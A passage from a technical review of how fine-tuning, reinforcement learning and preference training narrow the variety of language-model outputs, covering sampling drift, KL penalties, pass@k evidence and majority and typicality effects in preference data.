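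RAFT instead filters by rank. If we draw four responses from the reference model, keep the best and break ties at random, the probabilities of A, B and C become 0.09, 0.61 and 0.30. One such round has about the same effect as ten rounds of RWR. The next round compares the remaining responses with each other, so small differences in reward continue to matter. With a reward model that almost never gives ties, repeating the procedure exactly would eventually leave a single text.

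Without sampling noise, a correctness check should therefore be much safer for diversity than a ranking. But a real round fits a finite number of samples, which changes the result.

### Sixteen samples a round

Suppose a prompt has two equally good answers, each with probability 0.5, and both always pass the filter. In every round we draw 16 samples and refit the model exactly, so that each answer's new probability is its share of those samples. If the first round produces nine of one answer and seven of the other, the next round starts from probabilities of about 0.56 and 0.44, and the procedure has no tendency to return to equal probabilities.

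We can measure diversity by the chance that two independent responses differ, which is one minus the collision probability. If one answer has probability p, this chance is 2p(1 − p). The answer's share X of the next sample has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/16, so

E[2X(1 − X)] = 2p(1 − p) · (1 − 1/16)

Expected diversity shrinks by one sixteenth per round. After ten rounds it has fallen from 0.50 to 0.26, and after fifty to 0.02. Population geneticists use the same mathematics to describe genetic drift, in which a gene variant spreads or dies out by chance alone.

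Neither answer has an advantage here, so each keeps an average share of one half over many runs. But every run ends with only one answer, after about 22 rounds on average. If one answer starts at two-thirds, it is the one that remains in two-thirds of the runs. A lost answer never returns, because an answer with no samples gets no weight. Rare answers can disappear almost at once. An answer with a probability of 0.02 has a 72% chance of being absent from the first 16 samples.

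If K samples pass the filter, the expected diversity among correct answers shrinks by a fraction 1/K. A problem with four successes loses a quarter of its diversity in one round, and a problem with a single success loses all of it. Drift is therefore fastest on hard problems, where fewer samples pass.

Real training differs from this example in two ways. It usually stops well before the model matches the sample exactly. If the policy moves only a tenth of the way towards the sample shares, each round costs 1/1,600 of the diversity instead of 1/16. A hundred such rounds cost about 6%, and an answer missing from one sample keeps nine-tenths of its probability. (This assumes that the probabilities themselves move towards the sample shares. Small gradient steps on a softmax policy also favour answers that are already common, as long as wrong answers remain.)

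A real model also learns from thousands of prompts at once. If it chooses between proof by induction and proof by contradiction in a similar way on all of them, 16 samples on each of 1,000 prompts give it 16,000 examples of that choice, and the sampling noise on individual prompts mostly averages out. Training on similar problems can also restore an approach that the model has lost on one of them. But a consistent bias does not average out, so if the filter slightly favours induction on every prompt, the model will quickly learn to favour it too.

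Chance alone can narrow a real language model's writing. In *No Model Required*, Mitchell (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own output for six generations without any reward. Each generation wrote 80 documents, and the next was trained on 40 of them chosen at random. The model's phrasing became more repetitive over time. When Mitchell instead kept the 40 documents with the least internal repetition, the final generation used 42% more distinct three-word sequences and had a 30% larger vocabulary than under random selection. These scores measure repetition within documents, not how many different answers the model could still give to one prompt.

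### Variance accumulation

*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this result for gradient training. When a model repeatedly samples from itself and takes a gradient step to make those samples more likely, as if every response had earned a reward of 1, the gradient is zero on average. The expected parameters therefore don't change, but each step still moves the actual parameters in a random direction.

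If entropy is a concave function of the parameters along every possible step, random movement lowers it on average, for the same reason that the average of a concave function is at most its value at the average. The theorem is

E[H(π_{k+1})] ≤ H(π_k) − (μη²/2m) · tr F

Here η is the step size, m is the number of samples, μ ≥ 0 is a lower bound on how strongly the entropy curves, and tr F, the trace of the Fisher information, measures how sensitive the model's log-probabilities are to its parameters. The guaranteed loss of entropy grows with the square of the step size and falls with the number of samples, as in the example of partial refitting. Huang and colleagues call this effect "variance accumulation". The theorem concerns only the average, so entropy can still rise in any one step.

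The concavity assumption is restrictive. For a softmax policy with two answers, entropy is concave in the difference between their scores only when the more likely answer has a probability below about 0.82. The theorem does not apply beyond that point, so it can explain how a balanced policy becomes unbalanced but not how it then collapses completely.

A theorem in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) avoids the assumption by measuring diversity with the KL divergence from a uniform distribution over all correct next steps to the policy. This divergence is a convex function of the scores everywhere, so random changes to the scores with a mean of zero always raise its expected value. However, it is very sensitive to the rarest option and can rise a lot while the probabilities of the common options hardly change.

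They also tested this on a small transformer that learned to find paths between pairs of nodes in a 100-node graph. Policy-gradient training with rewards of 1 and 0 and no KL penalty reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs. As training continued, the number of distinct correct paths in 100 samples kept falling until the model produced only one path per pair. Accuracy on new pairs also declined. With a KL penalty, the model kept many paths but made more mistakes on the training pairs.

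Huang and colleagues ran self-distillation on Qwen3-1.7B-Base with grade-school mathematics problems, and entropy declined over the long run as predicted. They then gave every response a reward of −1. Entropy rose on many steps, but occasional large drops outweighed the increases. This reward punishes common responses more often than rare ones, which might be expected to raise entropy, so frequent reinforcement of common answers can't be the whole explanation of falling entropy. These experiments used a single random seed.

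The link to reinforcement learning is less direct. Huang and colleagues compared RL with and without a baseline subtracted from the rewards, a step that reduces noise in the gradient. Entropy fell more slowly with the baseline, while final training rewards were similar. This fits their account, although a baseline also changes which samples move the policy and in what direction.

With GRPO, if every answer in a group is correct, every advantage is zero and the reward produces no update, so drift stops on prompts the model has mastered. Filtered imitation keeps refitting the model to whichever correct answers it happened to sample for those prompts, unless the developer drops them or limits the number of rounds.

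### Bandit theorems with and without a penalty

*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies both noise and the advantage of common answers in a simplified setting, where a softmax policy chooses among K equally good answers with a reward of 1 and one bad answer with a reward of 0. Its first theorem is that under REINFORCE or a simplified GRPO without a KL penalty, the policy converges to a single good answer with probability 1 if the step size is small enough.

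The proof has a gap. It requires the expected odds of a rarer good answer, relative to the most common one, to fall at every step, but they can rise. Suppose two good answers have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the bad answer has a probability near zero, and REINFORCE takes a step of size 0.1. The update multiplies the rarer answer's odds by 0.961 with probability 0.8 and by 1.174 with probability 0.2. The average multiplier is 1.003, so the expected odds rise slightly. Dang and colleagues bound the average of the inverse multiplier instead, which doesn't imply that the expected odds fall.

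Once the bad answer's probability is zero, the difference between two good answers' scores under REINFORCE is a martingale (its expected change is zero) with bounded steps, so it can't move off in one direction for good. The policy would spend longer and longer near one answer but would occasionally switch to another. If the bad answer keeps some probability, it adds a push towards whichever good answer is more probable. This might make the collapse permanent, but the proof doesn't establish that. In a training run of ordinary length, a policy that almost never switches looks the same as one that has collapsed permanently.

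Their second theorem adds a KL penalty. If REINFORCE then converges, the good answers keep their relative probabilities from the initial policy. This matches π\*, which also preserves the ratio of equally rewarded answers, so a penalty can preserve diversity but can't create any. The theorem assumes convergence and doesn't cover how long it takes.

An ordinary KL penalty also limits accuracy, because it penalizes any shift of probability from wrong answers to right ones. Huang and colleagues propose a conditional KL penalty, KL(π⁺‖π_ref⁺), which compares only the distributions over correct answers. For each sampled correct answer, the program computes the log-ratio of its probability under the policy to that under the reference model, then subtracts the average log-ratio of all correct answers in the group. An answer with an above-average log-ratio incurs a penalty, and one with a below-average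 log-ratio gets a bonus. Wrong answers and groups with fewer than two correct answers contribute nothing to the penalty.

With exact optimisation and rewards of 0 and 1, the best policy under this penalty is the reference model conditioned on success, whatever the value of β, so in principle the penalty does not reduce accuracy. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO on competition mathematics. A conditional penalty with a weight of 1 preserved variety among correct answers about as well as an ordinary penalty with a weight of 0.3, and gave consistently higher accuracy over 20 passes through the data. On the hardest test problems, models trained without a penalty had poor pass@k scores, and the conditional penalty did better than the ordinary one. However, the penalty can only preserve answers that still appear in the samples.

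### Inverse probability scaling

Sinha and colleagues instead change the reward, using the inverse scaling described earlier. They divide each reward by its outcome's share of a GRPO group and limit how small the divisor can become, because very rare outcomes would otherwise get enormous rewards.

One of their experiments used a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. GRPO with an entropy bonus found both early in training, then sent nearly all its samples to the destination with more paths. With inverse scaling, the policy visited both about equally often but still used only a few of the paths to each. The method preserves diversity among whatever the developer defines as outcomes, but diversity among the routes to each outcome can still collapse.

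Sinha and colleagues also used HypoSpace, a benchmark in which each problem has a known, finite set of valid answers. The table shows the percentage of valid answers that appeared in the models' samples.

| Method | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Boolean programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0 | 31.6 | 9.5 |
| FlowRL | 12.8 | 26.9 | 10.7 |
| Inverse scaling | 43.9 | 90.0 | 60.7 |

These differences are large and hold across five random seeds. The 43.9% for causal graphs is the best of fifteen combinations of group size and limit on the divisor. The others ranged from 17.6% to 42.2%, with no steady trend as the groups grew, so the size of the gain depends heavily on tuning.

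In the drug discovery experiments, the number of unique molecules with a reward above 0.80 rose from 5,695 with REINVENT to 7,371 on one reward function, and from 1 to 1,478 on another. The second comparison is hard to trust because GX-Chen and colleagues found 5,433 such molecules with REINVENT on what appears to be the same reward. They used 10,000 evaluations instead of 5,000, but doubling the budget seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

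Counting outcomes works when many responses share a final answer or a molecule. In open-ended writing, nearly every response in a group of 16 is a different text, so each has a frequency of 1/16 and the scaling changes nothing. A developer would first have to decide which texts express the same idea, a measurement problem that embeddings only partly solve.

### Repeated sampling before and after training

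If training removes alternative solutions, trained models should gain less from repeated sampling. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by comparing base models with versions trained on verifiable rewards, across several model families, sizes, algorithms and benchmarks. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the base models overtook them with many attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made the models more efficient at finding solutions they could already produce, but had removed some others.

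Pass@k at very large k can overstate what a base model can do. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses have a 23% chance of including the right one. Guessing doesn't help with code, but pass@k can fall there too, as it did in the database experiments by Li and colleagues.

Dang and colleagues found a similar loss of diversity before any reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B on worked solutions to mathematics problems for ten passes through the data. Pass@1 kept improving, but pass@4 and pass@32 peaked early. They also drew 100 solutions to each test problem from Gemma. As training went on, these solutions contained fewer distinct final answers and sequences of arithmetic operations, and they varied less in meaning. When they continued training Qwen with PPO, pass@1 rose further, but pass@k at larger k could still fall. The fine-tuning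 data was fixed and didn't come from the models being trained, so repeated sampling can't have caused the initial loss. Dang and colleagues suggest that the cause is overfitting, which makes a model too confident in one solution per problem.

Overconfidence makes success rates vary more between problems, which lowers pass@k for a given pass@1. In the experiments, longer fine-tuning moved these rates towards 0 and 1.

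Sampling wastes many attempts on duplicate answers. The best ordinary sampling method gave Gemma a pass@4 of 0.67 on grade-school problems, while submitting the model's four most probable distinct answers would have given 0.83. Averaging the weights of an early and a late checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@k, whereas higher temperatures did not raise both. The early checkpoint evidently still contained useful alternatives, which the averaging recovered.

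Falling entropy is weaker evidence of lost solutions than falling pass@k. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that performance R and policy entropy H followed the curve R = −a·exp(H) + b during training, with fitted constants a and b. On this curve, performance rises as entropy falls, reaching a ceiling of b − a at zero entropy. They attribute the decline in entropy to a correlation between probability and advantage. When likely tokens also tend to earn more reward than average, reinforcing them concentrates the distribution.

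Some of this decline involves no loss of correct alternatives. Huang and colleagues split the entropy for a prompt into three parts:

H(π) = h(ρ) + ρ H(π⁺) + (1 − ρ) H(π⁻)

Here π⁻ is the model conditioned on failure, and h(ρ), the uncertainty about whether an answer is correct, is at most 0.69. They found that wrong answers usually had several times the entropy of correct ones. Suppose correct answers have an entropy of 10 and wrong ones 40, and accuracy rises from 20% to 80%. Total entropy then falls from 34.5 to 16.5, even though correct answers are as varied as before. Entropy can therefore fall steeply just because the model makes fewer mistakes. This effect can't explain a fall in pass@k, because a higher pass rate on every problem would raise pass@k.

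### Filtered imitation and policy gradients

With rewards of 1 and 0, imitating good samples is very close to reinforcement learning, though many people expect it to be gentler. Wang, Shen and colleagues prove for their planning model that, without a baseline or KL penalty, the policy-gradient loss at each step is the same as the supervised loss on the correct samples from that step. The methods still differ in how long they train the model on each batch, whether they penalize wrong answers, and how much weight they give each prompt.

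Gurung and colleagues tested filtered imitation on programming problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had solved at most twice in 64 attempts. They sampled solutions, kept the correct ones and fine-tuned the model on them once. In a second method, they had the model list several approaches to a problem and then write a solution for each. They also tried training on only the incorrect solutions from this method. The table shows pass@64 on difficult problems from three benchmarks, the last two of which were not in the training data.

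| Training data | Cobalt | LiveCodeBench | OJBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9 | 7.4 | 2.9 |
| 4 independent samples, correct only | 19.8 | 7.0 | 3.5 |
| 64 independent samples, correct only | 21.5 | 8.7 | 4.4 |
| 4 listed approaches, correct only | 30.2 | 23.1 | 11.9 |
| 4 listed approaches, incorrect only | 29.1 | 20.3 | 9.2 |

One round of ordinary filtered imitation hardly changed pass@64, even with 16 times as many samples. It didn't cause the sharp loss that several rounds of drift could produce. Training on incorrect solutions that followed different approaches helped far more than training on correct ones sampled independently, so for repeated attempts at hard problems, the variety of the training samples mattered more than whether they passed the filter.

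*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer comparison. Standard reinforcement learning maximises the pass rate ρ, averaged over prompts, whereas the paper's method, MaxRL, aims to maximise the average of log ρ. The gradient of log ρ is the average gradient of the log-probability over successful responses only, so following it amounts to filtered imitation with fresh samples at every step. It is also a forward-KL fit to π⁺, the model's own distribution over successful responses, because KL(π⁺‖π) equals −log ρ.

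The logarithm can be expanded in terms of failure at repeated attempts:

log ρ = −Σ (1 − ρ)^k / k, summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

Since (1 − ρ)^k is the chance that all k attempts fail, the gradient of log ρ is the gradient of pass@1 plus half the gradient of pass@2, a third of that of pass@3, and so on. Standard reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues prove that, with N samples per prompt, averaging over the successful samples gives an unbiased estimate of the first N terms. This requires changing one line of code to divide each advantage by the group's average reward, whereas GRPO divides it by the standard deviation.

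This puts more weight on hard prompts. If only one of 16 samples is correct, that sample gets an advantage of 15 under MaxRL and 3.9 under GRPO. If 15 of the 16 are correct, the wrong sample gets −1 under MaxRL and −3.9 under GRPO. On Qwen3-4B, MaxRL had similar or better pass@1 than GRPO and higher pass@k. It was also 7.9 to 19.2 times as efficient as GRPO for repeated sampling with a perfect checker.

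The gain probably doesn't come from protecting alternative answers to the same prompt. Huang and colleagues note that, for a single prompt, the gradients of ρ and log ρ point in the same direction and differ only in length. With exact gradients, MaxRL would therefore take the earlier policy, whose correct answers had probabilities of 0.30 and 0.15, along the same path until the ratio between them exceeded ten to one. MaxRL can still raise pass@k across a benchmark by training the model to solve problems to which GRPO gives little weight.

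### Longer training and outside help

Yue and colleagues' results come from particular training runs, and longer ones can do better. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks, keeping a KL penalty and periodically resetting the reference model to the current policy. The trained model did better than its starting point over a wide range of k, and it solved some tasks that the starting model never did.

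Resetting the reference model lets the policy move further from the starting model. If training reached its target at every stage, m stages with the same β would be equivalent to one stage with β/m. This extra movement alone doesn't explain success on tasks where the starting model earned no reward in any number of attempts the researchers tried. The model must have carried over skills from other tasks, which we can't predict from a theory that treats each prompt separately.

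*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a more direct remedy. The method uses pass@k to find problems near or beyond the limit of what the model can solve, adds teacher guidance on those problems, and then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate what the model has learned. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. This result doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues, because the teacher supplies solutions that the model rarely or never samples, so the filter has new solutions to select.

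### The text-davinci-002 episode

In November 2022 the pseudonymous researcher janus published an early discussion of collapse in language models on LessWrong. The post was about text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's instruction-following models, whose repeated samples were strikingly alike. The model tended to answer open questions with the same stock phrases, and when asked for a random number it strongly favoured particular ones. The post's original title, *Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF*, attributed the collapse to the wrong training method.

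janus later added a correction. Several credible sources had said that text-davinci-002 was not trained with RLHF, so janus removed the last three words of the title and asked readers to substitute "mystery method" for RLHF in the text. The observations about the model's behaviour stood. OpenAI's index of its models for researchers then named the method as FeedME, which it described as supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model samples that human labelers had given the top score of 7 out of 7. Its successor, text-davinci-003, was the one trained with PPO.

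Imitating only top-rated samples is expert iteration with a human filter, so a model can become very repetitive without a policy gradient in its own final training. But RLHF may still have contributed. OpenAI also wrote that it trained FeedME models by distilling the best completions from all of its models. Some of those models may have gone through RLHF, and imitation would then have passed on their narrow range of outputs. OpenAI didn't publish how many rounds it ran or how varied the top-rated samples were, so outsiders can't tell how much of the repetition came from sampling noise, from the models that generated the samples, and from the labelers' taste.

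## Preference data: how reward models favour typical answers and majorities

Raters' tastes matter in every form of preference training, because the target distribution π\* multiplies the reference model by the exponential of the reward, and the reward comes from people's choices between responses. Unlike the assumed rewards in the four-response example, rewards from real data depend on which side has the majority when raters disagree. They also depend partly on how typical a response is, because raters tend to like familiar text. A small KL coefficient magnifies both effects.

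### How a small majority takes nearly everything

Suppose people ask for a drink recommendation, and 60% of raters prefer an answer that suggests coffee while 40% prefer one that suggests tea. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward for coffee exceeds the reward for tea by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the reference model gives both answers the same probability, the target odds of coffee against tea are 1.5^(1/β). At β = 1, the target reproduces the 60/40 split. At β = 0.1, the split is about 98/2, and at β = 0.01, tea appears about once in 4 × 10¹⁷ answers.

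Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, state that when raters choose between two responses, a response preferred by a share p of them has a target probability proportional to π_ref · p^(1/β). Developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' shares to a power between 10 and 100. At β = 0.1, an 80% majority becomes 99.9999% if π_ref is equal for both responses.

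Slocum and colleagues extend the argument to choices that hardly matter to anyone, such as which of two synonyms to use, and say that the optimal policy would pick one word nearly all the time. Whether it would depends on β and on how evenly preferences are split. An exact tie leaves the reference ratio unchanged. With a 52/48 split and a reference model that uses both words equally often, the more popular word gets a share of 69% at β = 0.1 and 99.97% at β = 0.01.

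*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that the problem remains even if the reward model reproduces the raters' choices perfectly. The paper concentrates on β = 1, where majorities no longer grow but the reference model's leaning still matters. If the reference model suggests tea 90% of the time and 60% of raters prefer coffee, the target suggests coffee only 14% of the time. As the reference model approaches certainty, the raters' views stop having any effect, which the paper calls preference collapse.

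Xiao and colleagues found signs of this in Llama-2-7B. They drew two responses to a prompt and compared their probabilities under the reference model. One response usually had nearly all of the pair's total probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. But every extra token lowers a text's probability, so one response can be millions of times less likely than another just because it is longer, as they themselves suspect. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how often the model expresses each opinion.

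### Separating entropy from the reference model

The KL penalty does two jobs with one coefficient:

−β KL(π‖π_ref) = β H(π) + β Σ π(y) log π_ref(y)

The first term rewards variety, and the second rewards text that has high probability under the reference model. Xiao and colleagues looked for a penalty that would make the optimal policy match the raters' shares exactly. They wrote this requirement as a differential equation, and its solution is essentially the entropy term alone, with a weight of 1. Maximising E[r] + H(π) gives a policy proportional to exp r, so coffee and tea keep their 60/40 split regardless of the reference model's probabilities.

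In the four-response example, this policy gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.25, 0.31, 0.31 and 0.13. D was rare and poor, but its share more than doubles because a third of raters would still choose it over A. The problem is much worse with real text. A small model, OPT-1.3B, produced gibberish with a perplexity of 2,344, about as unpredictable as an even choice among 2,344 tokens at each step. With the standard penalty, its perplexity was about 7. Nearly all possible texts are meaningless, and the reward model had not learned to score them low enough to offset their number.

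Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the entropy term only to responses that are likely enough under the reference model, and kept the usual KL penalty for the rest. The KL divergence between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's, measured on pairs of responses, fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The method directly optimises this agreement with the reward model, so the improvement doesn't show that people would find the answers more representative.

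Slocum and colleagues keep both terms but give them separate weights, in a method they call Soft Preference Learning (SPL). With λ as the weight on entropy, the objective and its optimum are

maximise E[r(y)] + λ H(π) + β Σ π(y) log π_ref(y)

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/λ) · exp(r(y)/λ)

Setting λ = β gives ordinary RLHF. At λ = 1 the raters' shares count in proportion, apart from the reference model's remaining influence. The entropy bonus that GX-Chen and colleagues analyse is the same change, with λ = β + η. The optimum is π\* raised to the power β/λ, so λ/β works like a sampling temperature on whole responses. With β = 0.1 and λ = 0.2, the four responses get 0.22, 0.46, 0.32 and 0.002, compared with 0.13, 0.58, 0.29 and almost nothing under RLHF.

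SPL also has a version without reinforcement learning, which changes the DPO loss for a preferred response y and a rejected response y′ to

−log σ(λ log [π(y)/π(y′)] − β log [π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)])

To test it, Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on human comparisons of assistant answers, using DPO and SPL with β = 0.1. They drew 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and paired each of three diversity measures with each of three quality measures. In all nine pairings, SPL offered a better trade-off than DPO with a raised sampling temperature. In six of them, it also beat sampling methods that cut off unlikely tokens. At a temperature of 1.4, some of DPO's two-sentence stories about a doctor broke down into fragments of code, while SPL's stayed mostly readable.

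SPL probably stays readable because its loss compares only responses in the dataset, nearly all of them fluent, and so never directly rewards nonsense. The formula for the optimum doesn't explain this. If each token were independent of the ones before it, a temperature on whole responses would be identical to ordinary per-token temperature. In real text, it gives extra weight to openings that can continue in many ways, including openings that have already gone wrong. Strong entropy regularisation can produce gibberish, as it did with OPT-1.3B.

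In a second experiment, Slocum and colleagues drew 128 answers to each of 200 problems from two mathematics benchmarks. Ordinary DPO was best on easy and medium problems. On hard grade-school problems, SPL solved 10% more than DPO when both had 128 attempts, and it matched DPO's 128-attempt result with 84. A third experiment used multiple-choice questions. DPO made the model's confidence less accurate than it had been before preference training, but a moderately higher λ made it more accurate than before training, with similar or better scores.

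### Typical text

Equally good responses keep their reference ratio only if their rewards are equal. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that they usually aren't, because raters favour familiar text. Psychologists have long found that people like things more after repeated exposure, and that text which is easy to process seems truer and better. Zhang and colleagues represent this "typicality bias" by adding the log-probability of the response under the reference model to its true quality:

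r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

Substituting this into the formula for π\* gives

π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

If α is zero, B stays twice as likely as C. If α = β, the exponent is 2 and B becomes four times as likely. When two answers are equally good, the bias always favours the one that was already more common. Skobelev and colleagues point out that collecting more comparisons doesn't remove the bias, because it is part of what raters really prefer.

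To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. The response to which a base model assigned higher probability tended to have the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of 0.07. An increase of one standard deviation in the difference in typicality raised the odds of being rated more helpful by 42% to 47%.

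They also sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets. The preferred response was the more likely one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. This evidence is weaker because the comparisons don't hold correctness fixed and GPT-4 rather than people labelled one dataset.

Even in HelpSteer, one of two equally correct answers can be clearer or better organised, and such answers may also be more typical. Ratings are also coarse. For a later dataset in the same series, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that annotators consistently preferred one of two responses in 45.5% of cases where both had the same helpfulness score. Some of the estimated α may therefore reflect a preference for better writing.

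The size of the effect is even less certain. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, but the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole response. For a response of 200 tokens, the total is 200 times the average, so the matching α is 0.57/200, or about 0.003. The table shows what happens to a two-to-one ratio between equally good responses of this length.

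| β | With α = 0.57 | With α = 0.57/200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 104 to 1 | 2.04 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 3 × 10¹⁷ to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |
| 0.001 | more than 10¹⁷⁰ to 1 | 14 to 1 |

For long responses, typicality bias of the measured size therefore causes severe sharpening only when β is very small. The bias could have a much larger effect on answers of one or two words, though HelpSteer's long responses are weak evidence about such short answers.

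Many developers now use language models as judges in place of human raters. If post-training strengthened these judges' preference for predictable text, the bias could grow with each generation of models. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested this on two families of 7-billion-parameter models, using the models from every training stage both to write short stories and to judge them. The stories became more predictable after training, but the judges' preference for predictable stories hardly changed. When asked which story was better, no trained judge's preference for the more predictable one grew by as much as one percentage point. For the pairs that differed most, the upper bound on the increase was about five points.

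The judges did not share a clear typicality bias. At every stage, one family slightly favoured predictable stories and the other slightly disfavoured them. The experiment used ten prompts and two small models, so it can't rule out a modest bias elsewhere. A cruder problem was that one fine-tuned judge, when asked which text was "more creative", chose a story's words in random order over the story itself 87% of the time.

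### Verbalized sampling

Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy that needs no training, which they call verbalized sampling. The user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee with their probabilities instead of one joke. They argue that a collapsed model gives its most typical response to any prompt, and that when the prompt asks for a distribution, that response is a varied list.

When asked directly for a joke about cars five times, one model gave the same joke about a fork in the road every time. With verbalized sampling, it gave five different jokes. Across creative writing tasks, diversity measured by embedding distance was 1.6 to 2.1 times as high with verbalized sampling as with direct requests. People also rated the similarity of pairs of texts on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

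| Task | One at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Variety also made the output more useful as training data. Zhang and colleagues had two models write 1,000 mathematics questions with each method and fine-tuned smaller models on them. The smaller models' average accuracy was 32.8% without fine-tuning. It fell to 30.6% with questions requested one at a time, but rose to 34.3% with plain lists and 36.1% with verbalized sampling.

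These results show that aligned models still contain many of the alternatives they rarely give, but not that typicality bias made those alternatives rare. A small β, sampling noise or overfitting during instruction tuning could also make one answer dominate the responses to a direct request while leaving the others available to a different prompt. Asking for a list also makes varied answers easier to get, whatever caused the collapse, because each answer is conditioned on the ones before it and the model can avoid repeating them.

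Zhang and colleagues prove that a list with probabilities can reproduce the reference distribution if the model outputs the right probabilities. Whether models do so has to be tested, and the evidence is encouraging in at least one case. When Claude 4 Sonnet listed US states, the probabilities it gave were close to the states' frequencies in a large collection of web text, with a KL divergence of 0.12.

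In verbalized sampling, asking for a list of answers may matter more than asking for their probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original verbalized sampling prompt with a plain request for all possible answers to simple questions. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o's coverage was 93% for the plain request and 78% for verbalized sampling. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92% and 89%. Prompting also doesn't recover all the lost diversity. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026), putting some layers of the pretrained network back into the aligned model increased diversity even when both versions used verbalized sampling.

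A language model that can describe a distribution may still be unable to sample from it. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models that should have chosen evenly among several options gave the same one in more than 94% of calls. For some prompts, the leading option's score was over 14 higher than its rival's, which makes it more than a million times as likely. Even at a temperature of 2, the ratio would be over a thousand to one. A program that reads the model's stated probabilities and makes the random choice itself avoids this problem.

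### Raters who want different things

A preference dataset usually records which response won, but not why or by how much. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell prove that when choices depend on "hidden context" missing from the data, such as the rater's income, standard preference learning ranks responses by Borda count rather than by their average value to people. Borda count is a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others.

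Their example concerns Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. Suppose that mentioning the grants makes an answer slightly worse for 80% of raters, who lose 1 unit each, and much better for the other 20%, who gain 10 units each. Mentioning them is better on average, by 1.2 units per person. But raters prefer the answer that mentions them in only 20% of comparisons, so its reward is lower by log 4, and at β = 0.1 the target makes it about a million times less likely than the answer that leaves them out.

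Borda count also differs from simple majority rule, because a response's score depends on the other responses in the dataset. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers X, Y, Z, in that order, and 40% rank them Y, Z, X. Most raters prefer X to Y. But all of them prefer Y to Z, while only 60% prefer X to Z, so Y has the higher Borda count. If each pair appears equally often, the fitted Bradley–Terry reward of Y is about 0.31 higher than that of X. With equal reference probabilities and β = 0.1, Y is then about 21 times as likely as X under the target. Training can thus amplify a minority's preference because of which responses raters happened to compare.

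Chakraborty and colleagues go further in *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) and prove that a single reward can't align a model with groups whose preferences differ. The resulting policy suits the majority and neglects the minority, so the paper proposes raising the reward of the worst-off group instead. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) reports a similar pattern in DPO training. As training went on, the model increasingly favoured the preferred responses in the majority's comparisons and the rejected responses in the minority's.

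Xiao and colleagues blame the penalty instead of the reward, but both diagnoses can be right. A single reward can represent that 60% of raters choose coffee, and a policy that matches it would suggest tea to 40% of users. But the reward can't represent which users want tea. A more varied policy would therefore suggest tea in the right proportion, but not specifically to the users who want it, unless the model also learns something about who is asking.

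### Unanimous preferences

If raters split 60/40 between two responses, the Bradley–Terry formula implies a finite difference in reward, but if they all prefer the same response, it can match their choices only with an infinite difference. No value of β then keeps the rejected response in the target. Azar and colleagues (2023) pointed this out for DPO, as *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) recounts. RLHF suffers less because its separate reward model usually doesn't fit the data perfectly. DPO has no separate reward model and so lacks this unintended protection.

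In practice, most disagreement appears as unanimity in preference data. When each pair has only one label, every preference is recorded as 100 to 0. Even with three independent raters, a true 80/20 preference produces a unanimous vote 52% of the time. *VPO* (2024) describes how, as a result, the reward differences implied by a DPO-trained model keep growing unless training is stopped early, and the model moves further and further from the reference model.

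Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO), which uses the probability of winning as the reward instead of its log-odds. A probability can't exceed 1, so the reward is bounded. For each recorded pair, the IPO loss is

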